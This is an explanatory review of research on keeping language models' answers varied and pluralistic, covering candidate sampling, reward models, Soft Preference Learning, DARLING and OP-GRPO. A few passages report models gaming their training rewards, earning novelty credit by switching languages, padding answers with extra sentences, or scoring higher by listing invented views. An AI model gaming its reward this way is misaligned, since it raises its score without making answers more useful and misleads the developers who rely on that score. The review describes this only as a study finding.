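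To see how common this is, the team surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four answers. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3's default answer. The values came from two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious to secular and rational, and the other from "survival", meaning physical and economic security, to self-expression.

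People's preferences varied widely within every country, with many near the middle and a substantial share in each corner. The English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, and their range included only 41% of people's preference scores. The main analysis left out choices of the default Llama answer, so it may understate how many people the usual answers suit. The models leaned less towards secular, self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

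Developers usually generate candidates by sampling a model several times independently. On average across the models, a set of four samples contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. If the chance were the same for every prompt, 15% would mean that about 4% of individual answers were traditional. A rater would then have to read 23 samples to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional answer. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, since more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

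The alternative, negatively correlated sampling, makes an answer less likely to be included if the set already has a similar one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this by prompting a model once for four responses representing "diverse values". The prompt didn't name any particular value, but it raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

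They then tested whether models could learn each of the four values from the resulting data. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the candidate closer to a given value. When the candidates were sampled independently, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value only slightly more often than chance. This was true even when the candidates came from 21 different models, which fits the earlier evidence that models often give similar answers. When one model generated deliberately different candidates, the win rate rose to about 70–90%.

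The experiment is strong evidence that the candidate answers limit what a model can learn from training. A win meant only that an answer was closer to the target value, so the experiment didn't test overall answer quality. The same judge chose the training labels and scored the results. A request for diverse values may produce caricatures, so candidates that cover more values won't necessarily represent them accurately.

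The team used this sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and raters explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how raters differ on the same choice. They can't do this with HH-RLHF, which has one rater per prompt. The written explanations may also help researchers tell whether raters disagree because of values, taste or misunderstanding.

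### Do reward models and judges notice a split?

Even with enough raters, a reward model may learn the wrong thing from their disagreement. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings per item for Infinity-Chat, their dataset of open-ended requests, for a total of 18,750 quality scores for single answers and 12,500 choices between pairs. They compared people's average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models and four LLM judges, among others.

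The automated scores matched human ratings less closely where raters disagreed most and where people considered the answers similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues argue that current scoring methods assume a single idea of quality and may favor one of two answers that people like equally well. Some of the drop would occur with any imperfect scorer, because answers whose true averages are close together are harder to rank. It is unclear from these results how much of the drop comes from the assumption of consensus.

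Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether automated scorers detect disagreement among people. On MultiPref, an LLM judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs where people disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. Standard reward models also favoured one answer about as strongly in both cases, even when trained on every individual rating.

As a remedy, the researchers proposed a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer as well as an average. They measured how often it ranked a divisive pair of answers as more divisive than a pair on which people agreed, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On MultiPref, a standard reward model scored 46% and the new one scored 62%, while both predicted individual raters' choices with 66% accuracy. On HelpSteer2, the model best at detecting divisive pairs scored 65%, but it was about two points less accurate than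 the standard model at predicting raters' choices.

A developer could use such a model to find contested prompts and treat them differently, though at 62–65% it would miss many. The choice of judge would still affect which treatment looked best. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues had an LLM judge score responses to ambiguous requests, answers covering several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and replies asking the user what they meant averaged 6.94.

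## Can training keep a range of answers without lowering their quality?

Training can often preserve a range of wordings, stories or solutions without lowering quality. Since 2024, researchers have found several ways to make a model's answers to the same prompt more varied with little or no loss in automated quality scores, and some methods have improved both. There is much less evidence on viewpoints. Only one of the methods below came with a test of political stances, and at the setting used in that test, the answer favored by a 20% minority would in theory still appear in only about one in a thousand replies.

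### Raising the temperature

The easiest way to vary a model's answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which requires no training. At temperature t, the software raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. Any t above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely, including mistakes. If a model at t = 1 has a 99% chance of choosing a sensible token at each step and a 1% chance of choosing a bad one, it produces 100 tokens without a bad one 37% of the time. At t = 1.4, the chance of a bad token rises to 3.6% per step, and the model produces 100 sensible tokens in a row only 2.5% of the time.

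Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. At a temperature of t = 1, both sample stories are about a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. At t = 1.4, one of the two stories breaks down into non-words and fragments of computer code.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes another method that doesn't change how the models are trained. It switches between a base model and its aligned version token by token, and a threshold controls how much each contributes. Yang reports a better trade-off between diversity and quality than adjusting a single model's temperature gives. The methods in the rest of this section change the training.

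### Soft Preference Learning

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the KL penalty into its two parts and gives each its own coefficient:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

H(π) is the entropy, so α rewards variety. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref over the model's own answers, so β penalizes answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. As with DPO, developers can train on stored comparisons without a separate reward model.

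At the optimum, the odds between two answers are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where p is again the share of raters who prefer the first answer. The exponent on the raters' odds is now 1/α, so a developer can reduce it without tying the model more closely to the reference. The table shows the predicted share of replies that give the most popular answer when β = 0.1 and the reference model favours no answer. The last column is for the four policies of the income inequality question.

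| α | 55/45 split | 80/20 split | Inequality question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 88% | 99.9999% | 99.996% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 0.4 | 62% | 97% | 88% |
| 1 | 55% | 80% | 55% |

At α = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, which is distributional pluralism if the raters represent the population. Doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 raises a 20% minority's answer from about one reply in a million to one in a thousand, and a 45% minority's answer from 12% to 27% of replies. Measured variety can therefore rise a good deal because of near-ties, such as the choice of a character's name, while the less popular side of a real dispute remains almost absent.

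### More variety, and what it costs

To test the method, Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β fixed at 0.1 and α ranging from 0.1 to 1.1. They compared three measures of quality with three of diversity. The quality measures were the Arena-Hard win rate, the score from a separate reward model and the likelihood of the answers under the reference model. The diversity measures were the distance between the answers' embeddings and GPT-4o mini's ratings of how much the answers disagreed and how much their content differed.

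Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a higher temperature on all nine combinations. Some sampling rules discard the least likely tokens, which makes high temperatures safer. When compared with DPO using three such rules, Soft Preference Learning still did best on six of the nine combinations.

Quality fell when α was large, although the answers never became mostly nonsense. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best with α between β and 1. Errors in the ratings may explain part of the loss, and the reference model's weaker influence may also contribute. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula raises the reference model's odds to the power of 0.1, so an answer that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model starts out only about four times less likely. This reduces the reference model's bias between viewpoints,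 but it also weakens its preference for fluent text.

The test of political stances used the 60 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. Each model responded to every statement 32 times, and GPT-4o mini scored each response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). For a typical statement, scores varied about as much for Soft Preference Learning at α = 0.2 as for DPO at t = 1.4, and more for both than for ordinary DPO. Soft Preference Learning's responses were more coherent.

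This is evidence that a model's stances can become more varied, but not that they match those of any population. The scale has no neutral option, so a response that gives both sides still counts as agreement or disagreement. Nonsense can also count as diversity. GPT-4o mini scored one DPO response at t = 1.4 as "strongly agree" even though it had degenerated into code and run-together words.

### Repeated attempts and calibration

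The earlier comparison on school mathematics used a different Mistral-7B model, tuned on the UltraFeedback dataset. The full results show when variety is useful. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and MATH contains harder ones. When the model gets 128 attempts at a problem, the problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct.

| Model | GSM8K easy, 1 attempt | GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | MATH easy, 1 attempt | MATH hard, 128 attempts |
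|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 34.2% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 28.0% |
| DPO, t = 1.1 | 26.4% | 54.1% | 17.0% | 30.6% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.11 | 24.3% | 58.3% | 18.0% | 29.2% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.12 | 21.9% | 43.1% | 15.1% | 31.9% |

DPO is better for someone who asks an easy question once. Variety helps on hard problems if a correct answer can be recognised among many attempts. Even then, the best setting differs between GSM8K and MATH, and the advantage over a slightly higher temperature is only about one point on MATH. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p, which discards unlikely tokens, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard MATH problems.

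The gains in mathematics also say little about viewpoints. At α = 0.11, the formula still gives an 80% majority's answer 99.9997% of replies.

Soft Preference Learning also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct. On two multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge, DPO made the model less calibrated than it was before preference training. A slightly higher α made it better calibrated than it was before that training, with slightly higher accuracy than DPO. This reduces the kind of overconfidence that Santurkar and colleagues found in text-davinci-003, though these tests used questions with correct answers.

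### Preference-matching RLHF

Xiao and colleagues had proposed a method aimed directly at the raters' proportions in 2024. They asked which regulariser, R(π), added to the reward, would make the optimal model give each answer the probability that the rewards imply. They showed that it must satisfy a differential equation:

$$\pi R''(\pi)+2R'(\pi)+\frac{1}{\pi}=0$$

The solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy, so preference-matching RLHF maximises the reward plus the entropy. In the notation of Soft Preference Learning, α is 1 and β is 0. Since the objective no longer includes the reference model, that model's biases cannot affect the result.

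Unfortunately, the reference model also helps keep the text readable. One of the test models, OPT-1.3B, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which can form roughly 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Nearly all are gibberish. Even if each gibberish string scored 100 points less than a good answer, together they would be thousands of times more likely than that answer. The experiment supported this. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step, was about 7 for OPT-1.3B after ordinary RLHF and 2,344 after preference matching. The increase was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, from 5.5 to 7.2.

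Xiao and colleagues therefore developed a conditional version. It uses the entropy term where the reference model's probability is above a cut-off, and an ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They measured the mismatch between each trained model and its reward model by sampling two answers and comparing the preferences of the two models. A mismatch of 0 means the preferences are identical. These are the results behind the paper's headline improvements of 29% and 41%:

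| Measure | Llama-2-7B, ordinary | Llama-2-7B, conditional | OPT-1.3B, ordinary | OPT-1.3B, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 4.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Average length | 108 | 254 | 110 | 229 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.85 | 1.71 |

Fluency declined only slightly, but the answers more than doubled in length. Entropy fell, although the method is meant to raise it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the conditional version may concentrate on answers above the cut-off. They did not report reward scores or human approval, so it is unknown whether quality fell on those measures.

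The remaining mismatch averages 1.57, which is also still far from proportional representation. If the reward model's preference is 80/20, a model that always gives the majority's answer has a mismatch of 0.22, and one that always gives the minority's answer has a mismatch of 1.61. The OPT-1.3B experiment in the table divided the rewards by 0.1, which turns an 80/20 preference into odds of about a million to one. Without this division, the mismatch fell from 1.17 to 0.89.

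The test measured agreement with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and did not check which viewpoints the answers expressed.

### Choosing rare answers that are good enough

Another approach keeps DPO's training rule but changes the pairs of answers it learns from. Ordinary DPO pipelines often sample several answers and pair the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead form a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. They pair the most unusual answer from the high-scoring group, as the preferred answer, with the most typical answer from the low-scoring group, as the rejected one. The model learns to prefer rare but good answers to common but poor ones. An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare among the samples, or because an LLM judge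 considers it the most different.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked 10,000 times for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation. The original model used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table shows the share of distinct values among the valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes, and the score from a separate reward model. The two trained versions learned from fresh samples during training.

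| Model | Distinct values | Reward score | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 0.141 | 46% |
| DPO | 9% | 0.139 | 99.99% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 54% | 0.141 | 99.8% |

The method produced about six times as many distinct values as DPO with no loss of quality. But this is an easy case, because almost any name is as good as another.

In a harder test, on story writing, the trained models each supplied sets of five keywords for a title, and the original Llama model turned each set into a paragraph. With the top group limited to the top 10% of the reward range, the stories had 4% more distinct words than with DPO's keywords, and the reward score fell from 0.1638 to 0.1625. With the limit at 50%, they had 30% more distinct words, and the score fell to 0.1528. Raising the limit therefore increases variety and lowers quality, but quality drops only slightly at first.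 Lanchantin and colleagues measured variety in names, words and stories, but not in viewpoints.

### Multiplying quality by novelty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, build novelty into the reward with a method called DARLING. It samples eight answers to each prompt and uses a trained classifier to check which pairs mean the same thing. An answer's novelty is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. DARLING multiplies this share by the answer's quality score to get the reward, then trains the model with a version of GRPO. If only two of four programming jokes make the same pun, each keeps 2/3 of its quality score, while the other two jokes keep all of theirs.

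These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rates come from GPT-4o's judgments on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The last column shows the number of distinct meanings in repeated answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 43.5% | 4.34 |
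| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING improved the answers without the usual loss of variety. But part of its advantage in quality comes from omitting GRPO's normalisation by the standard deviation, which exaggerates tiny differences in reward. DARLING's lead in win rate over GRPO falls from 6.5 points to 2.6 when GRPO omits this step too. The gain in variety depends on both DARLING's main method and the omission, since DARLING with normalisation produced only 3.35 distinct answers.

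In competition mathematics, DARLING improved on GRPO by 2 to 4 percentage points with one attempt and by 8 to 10 points with 128. Training for variety therefore does not have to make single answers less accurate, although Soft Preference Learning generally made the first attempt worse. Li and colleagues attribute DARLING's gains to wider exploration during training, which lets the model find good solutions it would otherwise miss.

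Whether training for diversity lowers quality can depend on how novelty is defined. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, the mathematics model earned the novelty reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on the first attempt fell below that of a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

Automated scores can also miss a loss of quality that a user would notice. One prompt asked for a single shop to try for a leather wallet, with no explanation. Llama-3.3-70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it ignored the instruction and explained its choice each time.

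DARLING's tests counted distinct meanings and solutions. Two answers that back different policies would probably count as distinct, but so would two different arguments for the same policy. Li and colleagues did not test political or moral questions.

### Successors in 2026

Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to popular answers receiving larger updates. To correct this, they divide each answer's reward by the fraction of samples in the group that reach the same outcome. If six of eight samples reach outcome A and two reach outcome B, with a reward of 1 for each, the reward for A becomes 1.33 and the reward for B becomes 4. In theory, training then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward.

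A model trained with inverse probability scaling found more of the valid solutions than one trained with GRPO on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions. The share it found rose from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing 3D shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules. In another test, inverse probability scaling produced more high-scoring molecules than an established method for drug discovery.

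These outcomes are easy to count because a program can tell when two solutions are the same. To apply the method to opinions, a developer would first need a reliable way to group answers by viewpoint. Sinha and colleagues note that the method doesn't apply directly to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, which trains one model to answer under six numbered roles, using instructions such as "You are role 3". Each answer earns a novelty reward for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five, but only if it passes a quality threshold based on five answers from the original model. Without a role number, the model gives a single ordinary answer, which is useful for factual questions.

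When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades before MoDA training and 40 after it. The trained model's average score on seven tests of general ability was 10 percentage points higher than the original model's and 7 higher than that of Diverse Preference Optimization. It also scored higher on an embedding-based measure of variety, 0.48 compared with 0.27, but its training had rewarded distance between embeddings. The shades of blue are more persuasive evidence because anyone can count them. The diversity tests covered scientific ideas, creative writing and other open-ended requests, but not the range of political or moral views.

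*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) replaces the single quality score with comparisons between answers and adds a reward for differences in meaning within a group of answers. It reports better quality and variety than PPO and GRPO. However, these results are for role-playing, where a range of plausible lines isn't the same as a range of opinions.

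### When is a minority view good enough?

Most of these methods use a reward model to separate good answers from bad ones, and a reward model fitted to pooled votes gives minority views lower scores. Details unrelated to a minority view's merits can affect whether the language model still expresses it after training.

On the inequality question, if the rewards match the survey, job training scores 1.0 point below the minimum wage, a basic income 1.3 below and lower taxes 1.7 below. If the sampled answers contain only these four policies, the rewards span 1.7 points. With the limit at 50% of this range, Diverse Preference Optimization would put only answers within 0.85 points of the best in its top group, so the group would contain only the minimum wage. Training would then favour the majority's policy every time, as DPO does.

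If there is also one very poor answer that scores 5 points below the best, the top group extends to 2.5 points below the best. All four policies then qualify, and training favours whichever is rarest. This pushes the model towards giving the four equally often, which would overrepresent the 10% who want lower taxes. The method has no step for matching the population's proportions.

DARLING and inverse probability scaling avoid the threshold, but their results depend on where the reward scale starts. With two viewpoints and no KL penalty, both methods end up giving each viewpoint a share of responses roughly proportional to its reward. Scores of 3 and 2 give a 60/40 split, while scores of 13 and 12 give 52/48, even though the Bradley–Terry model predicts for both pairs that 73% of raters prefer the first answer. The problem arises because preference scores have no natural zero. It doesn't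 arise in mathematics, where a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0.

None of the group-based methods can reward a view that is missing from the samples. If a model expresses a view in 1% of its answers, 92% of groups of eight answers will not contain it. Training on a contested question may therefore need deliberately varied candidates, such as those Zhang, Milli and colleagues obtained by asking for four answers that reflect different values.

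## What happens when the reward pays for each viewpoint covered?

Most diversity methods reward answers for differing from one another, which does little to control which viewpoints a single answer includes. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward one answer for each view it contains from a reference list. After training with their method, OP-GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter model covered more of the listed views than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did when asked for several perspectives, and an LLM judge rated its answers slightly higher. The two models scored about the same on an outside benchmark. The results are weaker evidence about human opinion, because GPT-4 wrote most of the reference views and the reward does not penalise invented views. They also did not compare OP-GRPO with majority-preference RLHF.

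### Asking for several views, or merging them

One simpler way to get several views into one answer is to ask for them. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) first tried instructing the model to reflect diverse values and perspectives. The answers often followed a rigid "on one hand, on the other, therefore" template.

Modular Pluralism combines a main model with six copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, fine-tuned on news and social media posts from the left, centre and right. Each copy comments on the question, and the main model merges the six comments into one answer. The main model needs no retraining.

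Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 3,132 everyday situations, each with a list of relevant values. They checked each value against every sentence of the answer using an entailment model, which predicts whether one text supports another. The score is the percentage of listed values found in the answer.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 16.8 | 21.3 | 26.5 |
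| Prompt for diverse values | 13.7 | 31.1 | 27.9 |
| Modular Pluralism | 15.0 | 38.8 | 37.6 |

Asking for diverse values helped Llama 3 a good deal and made Llama 2 slightly worse. Modular Pluralism did better, except with Llama 2 7B. It raised Llama 2 70B's score from 19.3 to 36.3, so the main model's ability to summarise probably matters. The score measures only coverage, so adding values that aren't on the list doesn't lower it.

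Merging also loses some material and adds some. On average, the final answer reflected only 51% of the community models' comments. About a third of its sentences contained something that none of the six models had supplied.

The percentage increase in computation depends on the size of the main model. Feng and colleagues estimate that the six small models add about 10% to the computation of a 405-billion-parameter model. By the same arithmetic, they add about 300% for the 14-billion-parameter model that Fu and colleagues used in their test of Modular Pluralism.

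Wu and Bodhwani point out that reweighting the community models cannot recover a perspective that none of them supplies. But a developer can add another model. When Feng and colleagues added one trained on Asian or African cultural texts, the system's survey answers moved 5–7% closer to those of people in the countries concerned. This improved distributional pluralism, but it doesn't show whether individual answers covered more views.

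### Where OP-GRPO's reference views come from

OP-GRPO trains one model to give several views without being asked for them. This requires a list of views for every training question. Fu and colleagues took these lists from ValuePrism, a dataset that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) released with *Value Kaleidoscope*. ValuePrism contains 31,000 situations that people submitted to an online demo of an AI system for moral judgement. For each situation, GPT-4 listed the relevant values, rights and duties, about seven on average. For example, honesty counts against telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being counts in favour.

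Fu and colleagues found at least one redundant view in 16,123 of 31,028 situations. They removed the redundant views, dropped situations with only one or two views left, and had another language model, Qwen3-14B, add views where fewer than five remained. Human annotators reviewed and lightly edited the additions. The final dataset has 30,781 situations, each with at least five views.

### How the method matches views

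Supervised tuning on 16,000 examples first teaches the model to write a list of perspectives, followed by a prose summary for the reader. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on 12,000 situations then rewards the model mainly for the list.

To score a list, an embedding model measures how similar each sentence is to each reference view. Suppose two sentences about the minimum wage have similarities of 0.88 and 0.81 to the view "people have a right to a living wage", and the second also has a similarity of 0.74 to "pay should be fair". If each sentence were matched to its closest view, both would count toward the living wage view, and the fair pay view would seem uncovered.

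OP-GRPO therefore pairs the two most similar texts first, removes both from the pool and repeats. The second sentence then matches fair pay, because their similarity of 0.74 is above the cut-off of 0.70. The method also masks words that the views share with the question, because those words make unrelated views look alike.

In a test with paraphrases of reference views, the procedure found every correct match for 94% of the items. The best of four language models did so for 82% and took about 16 times as long. Accuracy is probably lower during training, because the sentences a model writes are harder to match than paraphrases.

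### The reward, with an example

For one answer, the reward is

$$R=1.5\times\frac{\text{reference views matched}}{\text{reference views}}+0.3\times\frac{\text{distinct views listed}}{\text{all views listed}}+F$$

The first fraction is coverage, and the second is uniqueness. The method counts distinct views by grouping sentences with nearly the same meaning. F is a format term between 0 and 0.2.

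Suppose a question has ten reference views. One answer lists five distinct views, and all five match a reference. Another lists twelve views, which fall into eight distinct groups and together match six of the references.

| | Five-view answer | Twelve-view answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5/10 | 6/10 |
| Uniqueness | 5/5 | 8/12 |
| Reward before format | 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05 | 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10 |
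| With equal weights of 0.9 | 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35 | 0.54 + 0.60 = 1.14 |
| With stepped rewards | 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20 | 1.20 + 0.10 = 1.30 |

The longer answer earns slightly more under OP-GRPO's weights because one extra match outweighs the repetition. Equal weights reverse the order.

The last row is closest to the actual training, which used stepped rewards in place of the two fractions. Any coverage below 20% earns 0.3, and the reward rises by 0.3 at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Uniqueness earns 0.3 if nothing repeats, 0.2 if the unique fraction is above 80%, and 0.1 if it is above 60%. Fu and colleagues say the steps stabilise training by making it less sensitive to small changes in similarity.

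The steps also mean that coverage above 80% adds no reward. An answer gets the full 1.5 for matching eight of ten reference views, or four of five. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so this reward does not train the model to favour an answer with all ten views over one with eight. The views that the model has most difficulty expressing are the most likely to be missing.

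The format term can change the order again. An answer earns up to 0.2 for using the right layout and repeating the names of its perspectives in the summary. It loses 0.2 if the list contains near-duplicate lines, though the term can't fall below zero. If both answers are otherwise perfectly formatted and the repeats in the longer one trigger the penalty, the five-view answer scores 1.40 and the longer one 1.30.

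### Coverage and quality after training

Fu and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 situations. Their main score is the average probability, as estimated by an entailment model, that the answer supports a reference view, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 also rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. The last column averages those ratings.

| Model | Coverage score | Quality rating |
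|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B trained with OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 4.73 |
| GPT-5.4 asked for several views | 39.2 | 4.58 |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 4.40 |
| Qwen3-8B asked for several views | 27.3 | 4.37 |

The trained model covered more views and received a higher quality rating than the same model did when asked for multiple views. The judge, GPT-5.4, rated the trained model's answers above its own, so bias towards its own writing cannot explain the lead. But the judge was not instructed to assess whether the answers presented each side fairly, and the study reports no ratings from people who hold the views.

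Even very small models scored well for coverage after training. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 43.9, above GPT-5.4 and only 3.3 points below the trained 8-billion-parameter model. It probably scored higher than GPT-5.4 because training taught it what kind of views the reference lists contain. It is unlikely to encode more information about human disagreement than GPT-5.4 does.

The wording of the prompt also put the other models at a disadvantage. It asked them to cover perspectives "such as historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints". The references are values, rights and duties, so an answer that discussed history and technology would have less room for what the test counted. A prompt asking for relevant values, rights and duties would have been a stronger baseline.

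The size of the gain also depends on the entailment model. With five reference views, Qwen2.5-3B scored 33.2 when asked for several views and 54.6 after training. These scores were 24.4 and 43.1 with a second entailment model, and 50.0 and 71.6 with a third. With ten reference views, the score with the third model rose only from 44.3 to 48.9.

Fu and colleagues conclude that OP-GRPO consistently outperforms Modular Pluralism, whichever entailment model is used for scoring. But on questions with ten reference views, Modular Pluralism scored 26.0 under the second entailment model, while the Qwen models trained with OP-GRPO scored 24.0 (1.5 billion parameters) and 25.8 (3 billion). OP-GRPO's advantage over prompting a model for several views is more consistent, and it also held when the team translated the prompts into Chinese.

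### Longer lists, repeated views and invented ones

Rewarding coverage encourages longer answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to match a reference and carries no penalty without the uniqueness term. When Fu and colleagues removed that term, the answers grew longer as the reward rose. This is a form of reward gaming, because the model can raise its score without making the answer more useful.

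Too much weight on uniqueness has the opposite effect. On questions with five reference views, it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7. The easiest way to avoid repetition is to list very few views. An answer with one view that matches one of ten references has perfect uniqueness. With equal weights of 0.9 on coverage and uniqueness, it would receive 0.99 before the format reward is added, or 55% of the maximum. Under OP-GRPO's unstepped weights, it receives 0.45, or 25%.

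With the chosen weights, the summaries from the three smallest trained models averaged between 314 and 349 tokens, compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism and 897 for GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model asked for several views. The higher coverage therefore doesn't come from giving readers more text. But these counts leave out the list of perspectives that the model writes before the summary. In one sample answer, the list is nearly as long as the summary, so the method reduces the amount of reading more than it reduces computation.

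Matching errors can also undo the benefit of the reward. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B without one-to-one matching and without fine-tuning the embedding model, it scored 30.1 on questions with five reference views. That was worse than the 33.2 it scored before this training, when it was only prompted for several views. Restoring one-to-one matching, still without fine-tuning the embedding model, raised the score to 42.0.

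None of the three terms penalises a view for being invented. Suppose the five-view answer in the earlier example adds seven invented views, all different. Coverage is still 5/10 and uniqueness is still perfect, so the reward before format stays at 1.05, while validity falls from 100% to 42%. Invented views can also raise the reward. If the twelve-view answer adds four distinct invented views, its uniqueness rises from 8/12 to 12/16, and its unstepped reward rises from 1.10 to 1.125.

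A developer could replace uniqueness with validity, the share of listed views that match a reference list. The five-view answer would still score 1.05, but adding the seven invented views would lower its score to about 0.88. However, a genuine view missing from the reference list would also count as invented, so the model would learn to leave it out.

Fu and colleagues did not report validity, so it is unclear how often their trained models list views that nobody holds. An earlier judge, GPT-4.1, gave the trained Qwen2.5-3B about 4.9 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests few outright errors but does not show whether anyone holds the views it lists. In the sample answer on playing video games when there is no work to do, the model includes a right to privacy, which seems barely relevant.

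### Are the reference views human opinions?

Fu and colleagues call the references "human reference perspectives", but GPT-4 wrote them and people supplied only the situations. The evidence that GPT-4's lists are relevant is fairly good. In a check of 10% of ValuePrism, all three annotators approved 91% of the values, rights and duties. The evidence that the lists are complete is weaker. Annotators suggested a missing item only 0.35% of the time, but someone who has just read a plausible list may struggle to think of what it leaves out.

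Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues also recruited 613 people from varied backgrounds to assess the lists for 100 situations. They found no significant differences between demographic groups, which is some reassurance that the lists don't favour one group, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may lean towards majority values. A model earns no coverage reward for including an unusual view that GPT-4 left out.

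The references also differ from the viewpoints in most opinion studies because they are considerations, and one person can accept many at once. The model's video game answer lists ten. Seven support playing, including happiness, autonomy and the duty to look after oneself. Three count against it: productivity, responsibility and the duty to contribute to society. OP-GRPO counts ten views, but a reader might see two positions, one with more than twice as many arguments as the other.

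The same problem would affect the inequality question. An answer could mention fairness, dignity, the right to a living wage and the duty to help the poor, and use them all to argue for a higher minimum wage. It might score high on coverage of considerations while covering only one of the four policies (25%).

In OP-GRPO, a position with seven reference views can receive more coverage than one with three, so how finely a list divides each position affects what the model learns. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about systems that weight their component models equally, where splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though no one's opinion has changed.

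### A benchmark with a changed question

OvertonBench is a better test of whether the training generalises, because its opinion groups come from people's own answers and votes. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 on it and the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428. The gap equals about six of the benchmark's roughly 460 opinion groups, which is too small to show that either model is better. Matching GPT-5.4 is still a strong result for such a small model. But Qwen's 8-point lead on ValuePrism questions disappeared, which supports the idea that some of that lead came from learning what those lists contain.

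A language model assigned both scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure whether people feel that an answer represents their perspective. Fu and colleagues changed the prompt so that the model looks for at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion and does not automatically mark an answer down for including others.

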